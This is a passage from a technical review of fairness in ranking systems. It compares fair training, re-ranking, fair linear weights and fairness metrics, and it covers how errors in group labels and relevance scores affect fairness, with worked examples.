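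### Settings that favoured DELTR

The comparison with FA\*IR has several weaknesses. FA\*IR always re-ranked the standard ranker's output, which placed the protected group lower than the group-blind ranker did in four of the five experiments. Zehlike and colleagues did not try re-ranking the group-blind output, although that ranker had the highest relevance on W3C and for Black law students.

Steps of 0.1 in p are also coarse for small groups. On W3C, the three targets were 0.005, 0.105 and 0.205. At 0.005, an uncorrected test with α = 0.1 would pass a list of 200 people with no women, so this target could hardly have had an effect. For Black law students, the highest target was 2.6 times their share of the data, and the lowest would have been negative. A finer search might have found a better balance for FA\*IR.

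The experiments also measured fairness by exposure, which DELTR's penalty targets at least approximately, while FA\*IR controls counts. They did not include Singh and Joachims's linear program, which controls exposure directly. Zehlike and Castillo designed both DELTR and the earlier FA\*IR, so the results need independent confirmation.

### A limit on what scores can do

Shubham Singh, Ian Kash and Mesrob Ohannessian argue for re-ranking in *Scoring Is Not Enough*. They study systems that score each item from its own features and then sort by score, as DELTR does. They assume ideal conditions, in which such a system has access to every item's true relevance and group, and to the frequency of each kind of query.

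An item's interaction is its relevance times its position weight, which is roughly its expected clicks. Unfairness is the gap between the two groups' average interaction within one list. The goal is to maximise

α × utility − (1 − α) × gap

where α is the weight on utility and is unrelated to FA\*IR's significance level.

Sorting by relevance maximises utility, but the gap depends on which other items are in the list. Suppose a query returns one item from group a and two from group b, all with a relevance of 1. The position weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.387, from the formula 1/(1 + log₂ i) for position i. Utility is 1.887 in any order, but the gap varies:

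| Order | Interaction of a | Average interaction of b | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a, b, b | 1.000 | 0.443 | 0.56 |
| b, a, b | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.19 |
| b, b, a | 0.387 | 0.750 | 0.36 |

The two b items have the same features, so they get the same score and stay next to each other. Scoring can therefore place the a item only first or last, although the middle is fairest.

A query with two a items and one b item has the same three gaps with the groups reversed. A model that scores b above a has a gap of 0.36 on the first query and 0.56 on the second. If the two queries are equally common, its average gap is 0.46. A re-ranker with access to the whole list can achieve a gap of 0.19 on both.

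The first theorem generalises the example. For any α below 1, there are items and a mix of queries for which no fixed score gives the best average result. It holds for any position weights that never increase down the list, unless the first and last weights have the same sum as the second and second-to-last, and so on for every such pair.

The proof uses two kinds of item with equal relevance, one from each group, so a score always ranks the same group first. Whichever group that is, some queries will have group sizes for which reversing the order would reduce the gap.

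This comparison understates the problem, because the best order often mixes the groups. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, which the theorem excludes, the order b, a, b has no gap, while putting a first or last leaves a gap of 1.5. For lists of nine equally relevant items, the proven minimum loss is 0.05 × (1 − α). The loss in simulations was about six times that minimum.

The second theorem covers randomised scores, including the Plackett-Luce model, as long as each item's score is drawn independently. Such a system will sometimes put all the items of one group on top by chance, even when the reverse order would be fairer. A ranker that reversed the order in those cases and otherwise produced the same rankings would have a lower average gap. For the two example queries together, the best Plackett-Luce policy is a completely random order, with an average gap of 0.37.

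### Plackett-Luce and beam search in tests

Trying every order is feasible for eight items, which have 40,320 orders, but not for long lists. Singh, Kash and Ohannessian therefore tested two faster re-rankers. Both sort each group by relevance and fill the list from the top. The greedy method tries the next item from each group and keeps the one that gives the better trade-off so far. In the first example query, it puts b first, which leaves a gap of 0.5 instead of 1. It then adds a, which closes the gap, and ends with the best order, b, a, b.

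Beam search works the same way but keeps several partial lists at once, in case a choice that looks worse now leads to a better list later. Keeping four lists worked best in the tests.

The first test used lists of eight drawn from five kinds of item, with relevance from 1 to 5 and alternating groups. The Plackett-Luce policy fell well short of the optimum. Poor training can't explain the gap, because the policy performed almost exactly as well as the best of all 120 fixed score orders. Beam search came close to the optimum at most settings, but the greedy method did so only when α was above 0.5.

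On real data, the re-rankers had to estimate relevance:

| Data and groups | Relevance model for re-ranking | Result against a linear Plackett-Luce model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS, African American and white defendants | Boosted trees (R² = 0.79) | Re-ranking at least as good when α is 0.2 or more |
| German credit, men and women | Logistic regression | Re-ranking better |
| MovieLens, popular and other films | Linear regression (R² = 0.09) | About the same |
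| MovieLens, popular and other films | Boosted trees (R² = 0.11) | Re-ranking better at every α |

R² is the share of the variation in relevance that the model explains. On COMPAS, with α below 0.2, the Plackett-Luce model reduced unfairness by lowering utility, while beam search kept utility high and unfairness low.

The COMPAS comparison is uneven because boosted trees can capture patterns that a linear model can't, though the paper describes the two models as equally powerful. On MovieLens, re-ranking lost its advantage when it also used a linear relevance model. The German credit result is stronger evidence because both methods used simple models. A second way of training the Plackett-Luce model, adapted from Fair-PG-Rank, gave similar results on that data.

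### One list or many

The second theorem depends on measuring the gap in each list before averaging. In the example with one a and two b items, a completely random order has an average gap of 0.37. But over many draws, each item gets the same average position weight, 0.629. By Singh and Joachims's measure, which averages exposure before comparing groups, the random order is perfectly fair and loses no utility.

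Singh, Kash and Ohannessian argue that a query usually produces only one list, so the gap within that list is the natural measure. This measure suits a vacancy filled from one search. The average across lists matters more for a news article that appears in thousands of lists a day, and the objection to randomised scores is much weaker in that case.

Fixed scores can also do worse than ordering each list separately when fairness covers many queries. In a test with equal weight on utility and fairness, the best fixed score had a utility of 13.27 and a fairness gap of 0.33. A linear program that chose an order for each list had a utility of 13.21 and no gap, while the best fixed score without a gap had a utility of 11.75. The test did not include randomised scores, which might have reduced the difference. At α = 0.8 and 0.9, the printed table shows the best fixed score slightly ahead of the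 supposedly optimal program, so the program's solutions there can't be optimal.

The theorems also assume that each item's score doesn't depend on the other items in the list, so they don't apply to models that use the whole list to score each candidate. They also don't apply to fairness rules about the scores themselves, such as a rule that scores should not reveal a person's group.

Applying the result depends mostly on knowing the true relevance. On W3C, the standard ranker's scores were heavily biased against women, so a re-ranker that balances utility against fairness would have counted moving any woman up the list as a loss of utility. Re-ranking is more useful when relevance estimates are good and each list has to be fair, while fair training is more useful when the estimates are biased but the training labels contain enough information to correct them.

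In other comparisons, which method does better depends on the measure. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) tested FA\*IR on the output of GNNRank, a neural network that recovers a ranking from pairwise comparisons. The combination had a lower overall error than a fairness-aware version of PageRank, but its error still differed between groups, so PageRank might be the better choice. EPIRA, a re-ranker that makes as few swaps as possible to meet an exposure target, reduced the exposure gap without improving accuracy.

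*Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* compares recommendation methods using an inequality index with an adjustable sensitivity. Changing the sensitivity reversed the order of several pairs of fair-training and re-ranking methods. Most of these reversals recurred in repeated runs.

### Fair weights for a linear score

Many institutions rank people by a weighted sum, with weights that people choose using their judgment. *Designing Fair Ranking Schemes* (Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues, 2017) searches for the smallest change to the weights that makes the list fair. In its example, a college gives equal weight to school grades and SAT scores and admits the top 500. It wants at least 200 women but gets only 150. The paper's system suggests weights of 0.55 for grades and 0.45 for the SAT, which meet the target.

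The search works because the order changes only at certain weights. A candidate with scores of 1 and 2 ties with a candidate with scores of 2 and 1 when the weights are equal, and they swap places as the weights pass that point. The list stays the same between neighbouring swap points, so the system has to check it for fairness only once. It stores the ranges of weights that give fair lists and looks up the nearest range when a user proposes a new weighting. With two criteria, a lookup took 30 microseconds, compared with 25 milliseconds to sort the list. With more criteria, the system uses an approximate grid.

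Asudeh and colleagues tried 100 random weightings of three criteria on the COMPAS data. They counted a list as fair if African Americans, about half of the people in the data, made up no more than 60% of the top 30%. Fifty-two weightings produced fair lists, and the system found a fair alternative for each of the other 48.

Asudeh and colleagues measured the change as the angle between the old and new weights. It was under 0.6 radians in every case and under 0.4 in 38 of them. Some of these changes are large, although the researchers describe the alternatives as close to the originals. With two criteria, rotating equal weights by 0.6 radians gives weights of about 84% and 16%. The college example needs a change of only 0.1 radians.

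The formula still scores everyone the same way, since group membership is not one of its inputs. *Responsible Scoring Mechanisms Through Function Sampling* (2019) gives the example of a company that awards all three of its promotions to staff in Chicago when it weights two criteria equally. With weights of 1.1 and 0.9, one promotion goes to someone in Detroit, without location being used in the score.

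Fair weights are much harder to find when there are several protected groups. *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* (Cai, 2026) used six criteria from COMPAS and set limits for African Americans, men and African American men in the top 50. Of 50 random weightings, 45 were unfair.

| Largest change allowed in any weight | Unfair weightings with a fair alternative | Smallest loss of utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
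| 0.025 | 2 of 45 | 0.03% |
| 0.05 | 7 of 45 | 0.08% |
| 0.075 | 16 of 45 | 2.5% |

The weights add up to 1 and average about 0.17, so a change of 0.075 is substantial. Even so, 29 of the 45 had no fair alternative within that limit. Utility here is the selected people's total score under the original weights, so the loss is meaningful only if those weights were sound.

Ties create a further difficulty because the system must choose which tied candidates to admit. If everyone has the same score and the selection must include someone from each of many overlapping groups, deciding whether a fair selection exists is NP-hard. Cai shows that the problem is manageable when both the selection and the number of protected groups are small.

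The closest fair weights also lie on the edge of a fair range, so a slight move back towards the original weights makes the list unfair again. Cai instead looks for the fair selection with the smallest loss of utility, then chooses weights well inside the range that produces it.

### Language-model rankers

Many search systems now use a language model, called a reranker, to reorder the results of a quick first search by relevance. Most rerankers have no fairness goal. In *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?*, Samuel, Van Durme and Yang (2026) compared six rerankers, three of which write out their reasoning before they rank. Each reranker reordered the top 500 Wikipedia articles for each query in a 2022 fair-ranking benchmark.

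The fairness measure was attention-weighted rank fairness (AWRF), which is 1 when groups' exposure in the top ten matches a target. The target combines the make-up of the relevant articles with world population figures. The groups were based on eight attributes, including gender, occupation and geography.

The rerankers changed relevance a lot but barely changed fairness. In one set-up, the initial search had an NDCG of 0.416 and an AWRF of 0.344. RankZephyr, the best reranker without reasoning, raised NDCG to 0.765 and had an AWRF of 0.336. Rank1, the best with reasoning, raised NDCG to 0.763 and had an AWRF of 0.343. Samuel and colleagues conclude that current rerankers, with or without reasoning, preserve the fairness of the list they receive.

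The study's test can't detect small effects. It treats two AWRF values as equivalent if they differ by less than 0.05, but all the values in the study lie between 0.33 and 0.35. The prompts also didn't mention fairness, so the study doesn't show what the models would do if asked to balance groups.

*Towards FairRAG* (2026) added a fairness goal to systems that retrieve documents for a language model to use in its answers. Two rankers designed to balance exposure gave the protected group a larger share of exposure than sorting by relevance did. A ranker that only randomised the order did not increase that share, and its utility was slightly lower than sorting's.

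### What each approach needs

| Approach | Group labels | To change the fairness target | Access to the ranker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Re-ranking | Every candidate, at ranking time | Change a setting | Its output only |
| Fair training | Training examples, and every candidate if group is a feature | Usually retrain | Training data and the model |
| Fair linear weights | A representative pool, when choosing the weights | Search for new weights | The scoring formula |

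Re-ranking is easier to add to an existing system than fair training. FA\*IR needs only the order of the candidates, while beam search and the linear program for exposure also need relevance scores on a meaningful scale. Engineers can improve the relevance model without changing the fairness step. A Plackett-Luce policy, by contrast, must be retrained to change the balance between utility and fairness.

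DELTR used the protected attribute as a feature in all five experiments, so it needed the same labels as re-ranking. Fair training can also require a lot of computation. *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* describes two earlier fair-training methods as too complex for large datasets.

Fair linear weights need no group labels in daily use. But they depend on the candidate pool for which the designer chose them, so Asudeh and colleagues recommend rechecking the results when the candidates change.

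Companies that rent a language model often can't retrain it or see its internal workings. They can still re-rank its output or use a limited form of fair training. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) uses a closed model's predictions as input features for a small separate model, which a company can train with a fairness constraint. The method needed only 4 features on one dataset and 10 on another. The tests included OpenAI's GPT-4o but covered classification, not ranking.

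## What the surveys find about fairness and ranking quality

Experiments like the ones on DELTR and FA\*IR compare a few methods at a time, while *Fairness in Ranking, Part II*, by Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, reviews fair learning-to-rank as a whole. The survey summarises published experiments but includes no new ones, so it is a better guide to the assumptions behind each method than to how much ranking quality the method loses.

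### The values behind each method

The survey classifies methods partly by the kind of bias they address. Pre-existing bias comes from society, such as when unequal schooling lowers test scores. Technical bias comes from the system, such as when a list has to put one of two equal candidates first. Emergent bias develops in use, such as when searchers trust the top results and come to expect similar ones.

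It also classifies them by whether they trust the scores, and by their idea of equal opportunity:

- **Formal** equality of opportunity judges people by their current qualifications, however they came by them.
- **Formal-plus** also requires the test to be equally accurate for every group.
- **Luck-egalitarian** equality adjusts for circumstances people are not responsible for, for instance by ranking each group separately and taking the best from each.

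| Method | Bias addressed | Trusts the scores? | Equal opportunity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FA\*IR | Pre-existing | Adjustable | Formal to luck-egalitarian |
| Linear program for exposure | Pre-existing or technical | Depends on the constraint | Formal or luck-egalitarian |
| Equity of attention | Technical and emergent | Yes | Formal |
| DELTR | Pre-existing | No | Luck-egalitarian |
| Fair-PG-Rank | Technical | Yes | Formal |
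| Google's pairwise penalty | Unclear | Yes | Formal-plus |

Much of this is the reviewers' interpretation, because few papers state the values behind their methods. Zehlike and colleagues could not identify the bias that Google's method addresses, because the paper on it does not explain what its click predictions contain. A method's settings can also change the values it reflects. For example, DELTR treats its training labels as fully reliable when γ = 0. Equality of attention, the version of Biega and colleagues' rule that ignores relevance, does not fit that rule's row in the table.

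The survey separates definitions based on probability, such as FA\*IR's test of group counts, from those based on exposure. Under FA\*IR, a list is unfair if it fails the test at any position, while under exposure-based definitions, later positions can make up for earlier ones. The two can disagree in either direction. FA\*IR passes the sorted list of six engineers despite its large exposure gap, but rejects a list of ten men, then 50 women, then 40 men, even though average exposure is nearly equal for men and women.

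Ekstrand and colleagues start from theories of how to share out goods, which recognise four grounds for a fair share: prior rights, compensation for disadvantage, reward for contribution, and fitness to use the good. Sorting by relevance follows the fitness principle, so on this view it is already one kind of fairness, and the loss of ranking quality under a fairness constraint is partly a conflict between two kinds.

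The two surveys agree that fairness is a moral question with no single definition, but they differ in scope and in how they use the word "bias". Zehlike and colleagues concentrate on the people being ranked. Ekstrand and colleagues also cover the searchers, and discuss measuring utility separately for each group of users. This matters for interpreting reported losses in utility, because an average loss of 1% could be a loss of 10% for a tenth of users and nothing for the rest. Ekstrand and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic deviation, good or bad, and keep "unfairness" for the moral judgement. Zehlike and colleagues take their three kinds of bias from an older scheme in which the word already implies unfairness.

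### What the evidence on cost amounts to

The survey's most direct claim about ranking quality is that fair training gives better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness than re-ranking does. Its only source is the DELTR paper, which Zehlike also co-wrote. The survey's explanation is that fair training looks for the best balance between the two, but some re-rankers do too, including the linear program for exposure. A later theorem, in *Scoring Is Not Enough*, supports re-ranking when relevance is known and fairness has to hold in each list.

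DELTR's results also vary from paper to paper. It usually kept more relevance than FA\*IR in the DELTR paper's experiments, but barely reduced disparity in Fair-PG-Rank's. *Learning Fair Ranking Policies via Differentiable Optimization of Ordered Weighted Averages* tested DELTR and FULTR on Yahoo and MSLR search data and found that both had competitive DCG but relatively high fairness violations. Two methods with an optimisation step inside the model, one of them the paper's own, came much closer to the fairness target. Each of the three papers compared its own method with others.

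Zehlike and colleagues also argue that fairness does not always reduce utility. One of their examples is a 2018 Spotify study by Rishabh Mehrotra and colleagues, with 400,000 users, 49,000 artists and 5,000 playlists. A playlist counted as fair if its artists ranged from little-known to popular. Choosing playlists only for fairness lowered estimated user satisfaction by 35%, but giving fairness up to 20% of the weight did not lower it significantly. Accounting for each listener's tolerance of unfamiliar artists further improved the balance between fairness and satisfaction. Mehrotra and colleagues estimated satisfaction from logged data and studied whole playlists, not the order within them.

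Their other example is a ride-hailing study by Tom Sühr and colleagues, with 1,462 drivers and 231,268 jobs. Balancing drivers' incomes against passengers' waiting times did better on both than always sending the worst-off driver, probably because drivers ended up better placed for their next jobs. Zehlike and colleagues caution that this result may be specific to the dataset. Some of the evidence that fairness can come without loss is therefore from problems quite different from ranking job applicants.

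### One change, four measures of loss

Reported losses depend heavily on how the researchers measure utility. In Zehlike and colleagues' university example, the eight applicants score 14, 12, 11, 10, 8, 7, 6 and 4, and the top four get interviews. To balance men and women in every prefix, the university swaps the second and third applicants, and also the fourth and fifth. The same change gives these results:

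| Measure of utility | Before | After | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total score of the top four | 47 | 45 | 4.3% |
| DCG of the top four | 31.4 | 30.4 | 3.2% |
| DCG of all eight | 40.2 | 40.0 | 0.5% |
| Kendall's tau | 1 | 0.86 | 2 of 28 pairs reversed |

The loss in the first row is eight times the loss in the third. The man who loses his interview only drops to fifth place, so he still counts towards the DCG of all eight. Papers use all of these kinds of measure. The FA\*IR experiments used NDCG over lists of up to 1,500 people, the Fair-PG-Rank experiments on Yahoo data used the top ten, and the DELTR experiments on students used Kendall's tau, so a 1% loss in one of these papers cannot be compared with a 1% loss in another.

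Papers also use different fairness targets. One might report the loss in ranking quality from requiring proportional counts, and another the loss from making exposure proportional to relevance, which is often a much smaller change. The scores may also be wrong. If the university's test understates every woman's ability by two points, the total true score of the top four is the same before and after the fairness constraint is applied, so the 4.3% loss is not real.

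### Datasets chosen because they were available

Zehlike and colleagues list 19 datasets from the papers they review. They find that researchers rarely justify their choice of dataset, except by noting that it is available and has a score to sort by. One paper uses 1.3 million flights with the airline as the protected attribute, and another groups 357 astronauts by their college subject. Researchers can use such data to check that an algorithm runs correctly, but they can learn little from it about discrimination.

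The three best-known datasets about people have problems of their own:

- **COMPAS** contains risk scores and criminal histories for 7,214 people from Broward County, Florida. It comes from the criminal courts, so the survey considers it out of scope for methods that share out a benefit. The papers it criticises for using COMPAS this way include earlier work by all three of the survey's authors.
- **German Credit** labels 1,000 people as good or bad credit risks. Ranking papers have instead sorted them by the size or length of their loans, neither of which is an obvious measure of merit. Some papers define "young" as under 25 and others as under 35.
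- **The law school data** has no single measure of relevance. Some researchers rank the students by their score on the LSAT admission test, but the DELTR experiments used first-year grades, so a "loss of relevance" means something different in each case.

The search datasets have better relevance labels but often no groups of people. The Yahoo dataset has no protected attribute, so Fair-PG-Rank could use it only for individual fairness.

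The survey recommends that researchers state the values behind a method and the setting it is meant for, explain the moral consequences of technical choices such as handling only two groups, and compare only methods with compatible goals. According to the survey, for example, the comparison between Fair-PG-Rank and DELTR may mean little because the two define unfair exposure differently. These recommendations are judgements about good practice, but the mismatched measures and datasets strongly support them.

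### Three lists and four verdicts

The choice of fairness measure can reverse a result even when everything else is the same. Suppose three men (M) and three women (W) are equally relevant, and a site could show any of these lists:

| Measure | M W W W M M | W M M M W W | M W M W M W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women's average exposure compared with men's, logarithmic weights | −10% | +12% | −25% |
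| The same, if attention halves at each place | −20% | +25% | −50% |
| Mixed pairs with the woman higher | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Prefix unfairness (0 is best) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The last row is Yang and Stoyanovich's rND, calculated at every position instead of every tenth. It gives the best score to the alternating list, which has the largest exposure gap of the three. In the first list, women are behind on exposure but ahead on the pairwise measure. The second list is the mirror image of the first, so both results reverse.

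Raj and Ekstrand (2020), in *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, wrote the main measures in a common notation to show how they differ. Some measures assume that attention falls logarithmically down the ranking, others that a fixed share of users stops at each position. In a third model, users are more likely to stop after a relevant result, so an item's exposure also depends on the items above it.

Turning a rule into a measure can also change its meaning. Raj and Ekstrand turn FA\*IR's test into a score by averaging its probability over all prefixes. With p = 0.5, a list of four men followed by four women fails the test at place four, where the probability is 0.06. But the average over the eight prefixes is 0.33, because higher probabilities at the lower places offset the low ones at the top. FA\*IR was designed to prevent lower places from making up for the top ones in this way.

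The later published version, *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Results* (Raj and Ekstrand, 2022), applied the measures to the same data and experimental set-up in three information access tasks and tested how sensitive each measure is to its settings. *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues, 2023) reports that the measures in this comparison showed no clear consensus across datasets.

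Raj and Ekstrand also found that relevance and group labels in real data were often incomplete, and that some groups had no relevant items for a query. Merit-based ratios are undefined in that case because they divide by a group's relevance.

### What the measures guarantee

Schumacher and colleagues used proofs, artificial lists and real search data to check eleven measures against thirteen properties one might expect them to have. Most of the properties concern equally relevant candidates, so that any disadvantage comes from group membership. The table shows four of the questions they asked.

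| Measure | Shows which group is behind? | Fixed range? | Always gives more weight to swaps near the top? | Same extremes for any list length and group size? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prefix measures (rND, rRD, rKL) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Attention-weighted rank fairness (AWRF) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Exposure difference | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exposure ratio and merit-based measures | Yes | No | Yes | No |
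| Pairwise statistical parity | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Averaging the exposure ratio over several rankings can also show a bias where none exists. Suppose a site shows one man and one woman, equally relevant, in both orders equally often. Her exposure divided by his is 1.58 when she is first and 0.63 when he is first. The average is 1.11, which looks like a bias towards women. Dividing his exposure by hers also gives an average of 1.11, so the same site can appear to favour either group. The difference between their exposures averages zero. Researchers who want a ratio can average each group's exposure first and then divide, as Raj and Ekstrand do.

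The scale of the gap in average exposure depends on the length of the list. If all the men rank above an equal number of women, the gap is 0.32 in a list of six, 0.27 in a list of ten and only 0.10 in a list of 100. The ordering is equally extreme in all three lists, but a researcher who compared the figures would conclude that the longest list was much fairer.

Group size also affects fairness scores, to the disadvantage of minorities. In a list of ten people with one woman, ranking her last gives an exposure gap of 0.18, while ranking her first gives a gap of 0.61 in the other direction. The worst position for her therefore scores as fairer than the best. Schumacher and colleagues found this pattern in nearly all the measures they plotted, and they warn that a low score can hide discrimination against a small group.

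Merit-based fairness measures depend on where the relevance scale starts. Suppose men average 0.60 in exposure and 0.8 in relevance, and women 0.50 and 0.6. Women then get 11% more exposure per unit of relevance than men, but adding 1 to every relevance score leaves them with 6% less. When Schumacher and colleagues made this kind of change to five queries from real data, the result reversed in two of them. Rescaling scores to a common range is routine in machine learning, so such a reversal could easily go unnoticed.

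But failing a property is not always a defect. One property requires a measure to fall whenever someone outside the protected group is added to the end of the list. AWRF fails it in an example where the protected group makes up 25% of the population but receives 39% of the exposure in a list of two. Adding a third person from the other group lowers the protected group's share to 30%. AWRF rises because the list is now closer to its target, which is correct for a measure of proportional exposure. The property suits a one-sided goal like FA\*IR's.

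### Expected exposure and the TREC track

Expected exposure loss, which Raj and Ekstrand credit to Diaz and colleagues (2020), compares a system with an ideal randomised ranking. The ideal always puts more relevant items above less relevant ones and orders ties at random. Each item's average exposure under this ideal is its target, and the loss is the sum of squared differences between actual and target exposure. (Raj and Ekstrand apply the same formula to groups.)

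Suppose two of three items are relevant. With logarithmic weights, each relevant item has a target exposure of 0.815, the average of the weights for first and second place, and the third item has a target of 0.5. The loss is a disparity term minus a relevance term, plus a constant of 1.580. The disparity term is the sum of squared exposures, which falls as exposure becomes more even. The relevance term is twice the sum of each item's exposure times its target, which rises as the relevant items get more exposure.

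| System | Disparity | Relevance | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One fixed list, relevant items first | 1.648 | 3.160 | 0.068 |
| Completely random order | 1.514 | 3.027 | 0.066 |
| Relevant items first, in random order | 1.580 | 3.160 | 0 |

The fixed list has perfect NDCG but a slightly higher loss than a random order, because one relevant item always gets more attention than the other. Only the third system is both accurate and fair, and it loses no utility. Under this measure, fairness and ranking quality conflict much less than they do under equal exposure.

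The result depends on how finely the labels grade relevance. If assessors mark all six software engineers as "suitable", the ideal is a completely random order with equal exposure. If the labels run from 0.82 down to 0.77 with no ties, the sorted list has a loss of zero despite its 45% exposure gap. The measure uses only the order of the labels, so it doesn't matter where the scale starts, but a difference of 0.01 counts as full justification for ranking one person above another.

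The Fair Ranking track at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), an annual event run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives research teams the same documents, queries and measures, which removes several obstacles to comparing their results. In 2019 and 2020, teams ranked academic papers and had to treat groups of authors fairly. In 2019, the organisers did not reveal the groups in advance, to test whether a system was fair under more than one definition. In 2021, teams ranked Wikipedia articles that needed editing.

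Results are still hard to compare from year to year because the track also changed its measure, from expected exposure loss in 2020 to AWRF by 2022.

Visser (2022), in *Investigating fair rankers under the expected exposure framework*, used the 2020 data to examine why two systems fell short. One was LambdaMART, a standard learning-to-rank method that always returns the same list for a query. Making it more accurate did not help, but re-ranking its output for fairness helped most. This fits the three-item example, since even a perfectly accurate fixed list cannot reach zero loss when items tie. The other, Advantage Controller, was already designed for fairness and did benefit from more accurate relevance estimates. Visser cautions that the 2020 dataset is too small to show whether these findings hold more widely, and recommends that the track release a larger one.

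## Errors in group labels, relevance scores and attention estimates

Fair ranking methods use up to three inputs: each person's group, each person's relevance, and the attention each position gets. Most of the experiments described so far treated all three as correct. Real sites often have to estimate them, and errors in the estimates can make a ranking unfair even when it scores well on a fairness measure.

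### Guessed group labels

Suppose 20 of 100 applicants are women, and a site guesses each applicant's sex and is wrong for one in five women and one in five men. The site labels 32 people as women, of whom 16 are men, and 68 as men, of whom 4 are women. It uses these labels to fill a quota that reserves five of the top ten places for women. If scores are unrelated to sex, the top ten contains 2.8 women on average, and only about 7% of such lists have at least five women. If every man outscores every woman, mislabelled men take all five reserved places and the list has no women, even though the quota is met according to the site's labels.

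Law or custom often stops companies from asking people which group they belong to, so the companies guess. Some US lenders and health insurers, for example, infer race from surnames and addresses. *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson, 2021) tests how such guesses affect DetConstSort, a re-ranker that LinkedIn researchers developed for the company's recruiter search. DetConstSort gives each group at least its target share of the places in every prefix of the ranking, rounded down, and moves higher-scoring candidates up as far as those minimums allow.

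They re-ranked 3,251 chess players, 3,308 US start-up founders and 1,115 equestrians, using four combinations of tools that guess race and gender from names or photographs. The tools tended to label minorities as white. For comparison, they also ran DetConstSort with reference labels, which were self-reported for gender but judged by crowd workers from photographs for race.

On the chess data, all four combinations produced much less fair lists than the reference labels did, and one produced a less fair list than no re-ranking at all. That combination labelled 15 white men and two Asian men as Hispanic, and three Hispanic men as white. The men wrongly labelled as Hispanic filled places meant for Hispanic men, so Hispanic men had a smaller share of the list than before re-ranking. The guessed labels worked better on the equestrian data, but Asian men remained under-represented with most of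 the tools.

NDCG barely changed in any of these cases, so monitoring only ranking quality would not reveal the failure. Ghosh and colleagues advise against using inferred labels for fair ranking unless they are extremely accurate.

### Counting people by probability

A tool that guesses someone's group usually also gives a probability, but a re-ranker that keeps only the most likely label discards it. *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes* (Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2022) uses the probabilities directly, so ten people who each have a 30% chance of being a woman count as three women.

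Their method finds the most valuable list under upper limits like those of Celis and colleagues, but applies the limits to expected counts. For every group g and prefix length k, it requires

Σ P(i, g) × x(i, j) ≤ U(k, g) × (1 + a × γ(k)), over all items i and positions j from 1 to k

P(i, g) is the probability that item i belongs to group g, while x(i, j) and the original limit U(k, g) are as in Celis and colleagues' program. The term a × γ(k) is slack, with a = 1 − 1/(2√c) for a chosen constant c above 1, and

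γ(k) = 12 × log(2nG/δ) × √(1/U(k))

Here n is the length of the list, G is the number of groups, δ is the acceptable chance of failure, and U(k) is the smallest limit at position k.

The slack is larger near the top because chance matters more in short prefixes. If everyone is equally likely to be a man or a woman, the first two people have the same sex half the time, whatever the ranking. Strict limits on expected counts can also exclude every useful list, even when some useful lists nearly meet the original limits.

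With probability at least 1 − δ, no true group in the best list under this rule exceeds its original limit by more than a factor of 1 + cγ(k) in any prefix. The list is also at least as valuable as any list that meets a tighter version of this guarantee, with c − √c in place of c. Finding the best list exactly is NP-hard, so the practical algorithm solves a linear program and rounds the result, which slightly weakens both guarantees.

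Mehrotra and Vishnoi also prove that no method can do much better as lists get longer. If a group may have up to half the places and a 5% chance of failure is acceptable, then for some sets of label probabilities, no ranking can guarantee a limit below 7 in the first ten places, or below 56 in the first hundred.

The guarantee is far looser than this at ordinary list lengths. For two groups, a list of 25 and δ = 0.05, it would allow more than 300 people from one group, so it rules out no list. The experiments used γ(k) = √(1/U(k))/20, which is about 1,800 times smaller than the formula gives. The evidence for the method on short lists is therefore experimental.

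In each test, the method chose 25 of 500 items, with equal representation as the target. The table gives a fairness score that ranges from 0 at worst to 1 when groups have equal counts at every fifth position. The existing re-rankers include Singh and Joachims's linear program and a greedy version of Celis and colleagues' method, both given only the most likely label for each item.

| Data | Existing re-rankers | Probabilities used only to choose the 25 | Mehrotra and Vishnoi's method |
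| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial, two groups | at most 0.68 under strict limits | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Image search results for gender-stereotyped occupations | at most 0.77 | at most 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Chess players, four groups by race and sex | 0.61 | at most 0.53 | 0.67 |

In the artificial data, 40% of minority labels and 10% of majority labels were wrong. Ranking without any constraint had a fairness score of 0.75, and the existing re-rankers made the list less fair. The new method kept at least 98% of the maximum utility.

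The theory assumes that the probabilities are correct and that errors for different people are independent. A name-based tool can break both assumptions by making the same mistake for everyone with a similar surname. Of the people in the chess data who were given a probability above 75% of being non-white men, only 31% had that label. The method still had the highest score, but such errors could do more harm elsewhere.

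All the fair methods improved on the unconstrained chess ranking here, unlike in Ghosh and colleagues' test, perhaps because the targets differed. Most players in the unconstrained list are white men, which is far from equal shares for four groups, so even inaccurate labels can bring the list closer to that target.

### Testing relevance as a measure of merit

In *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, Balagopalan and colleagues devised tests for their five conditions for using relevance as a measure of merit. They simulated clicks on two artificial datasets and on Wikipedia articles for one query from the TREC track, then trained a model to infer relevance from the clicks.

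| Condition | Test | Result on all three datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credibility | Items with higher true grades have higher median scores | Met |
| Consistency | Scores settle as training continues | Met |
| Stability | Training runs with different random seeds give similar scores | Met |
| Comparability | Scores have a rank correlation of at least 0.3 with true relevance, and the ratio of group averages is right | Correlation too low, ratio right |
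| Availability | Scores have the same distribution as true relevance | Not met |

The rank correlations were 0.09, 0.23 and 0.27. A score can therefore pass the credibility test, which compares medians, and still be a poor indicator of which of two people is more relevant. Group averages were more accurate. On the Wikipedia data, one group's average relevance was 1.04 times the other's, and the ratio based on inferred scores was 1.02. This suggests that click-based scores are safer for group rules than for individual ones, although the artificial groups were designed to have equal average relevance, which made that test easy.

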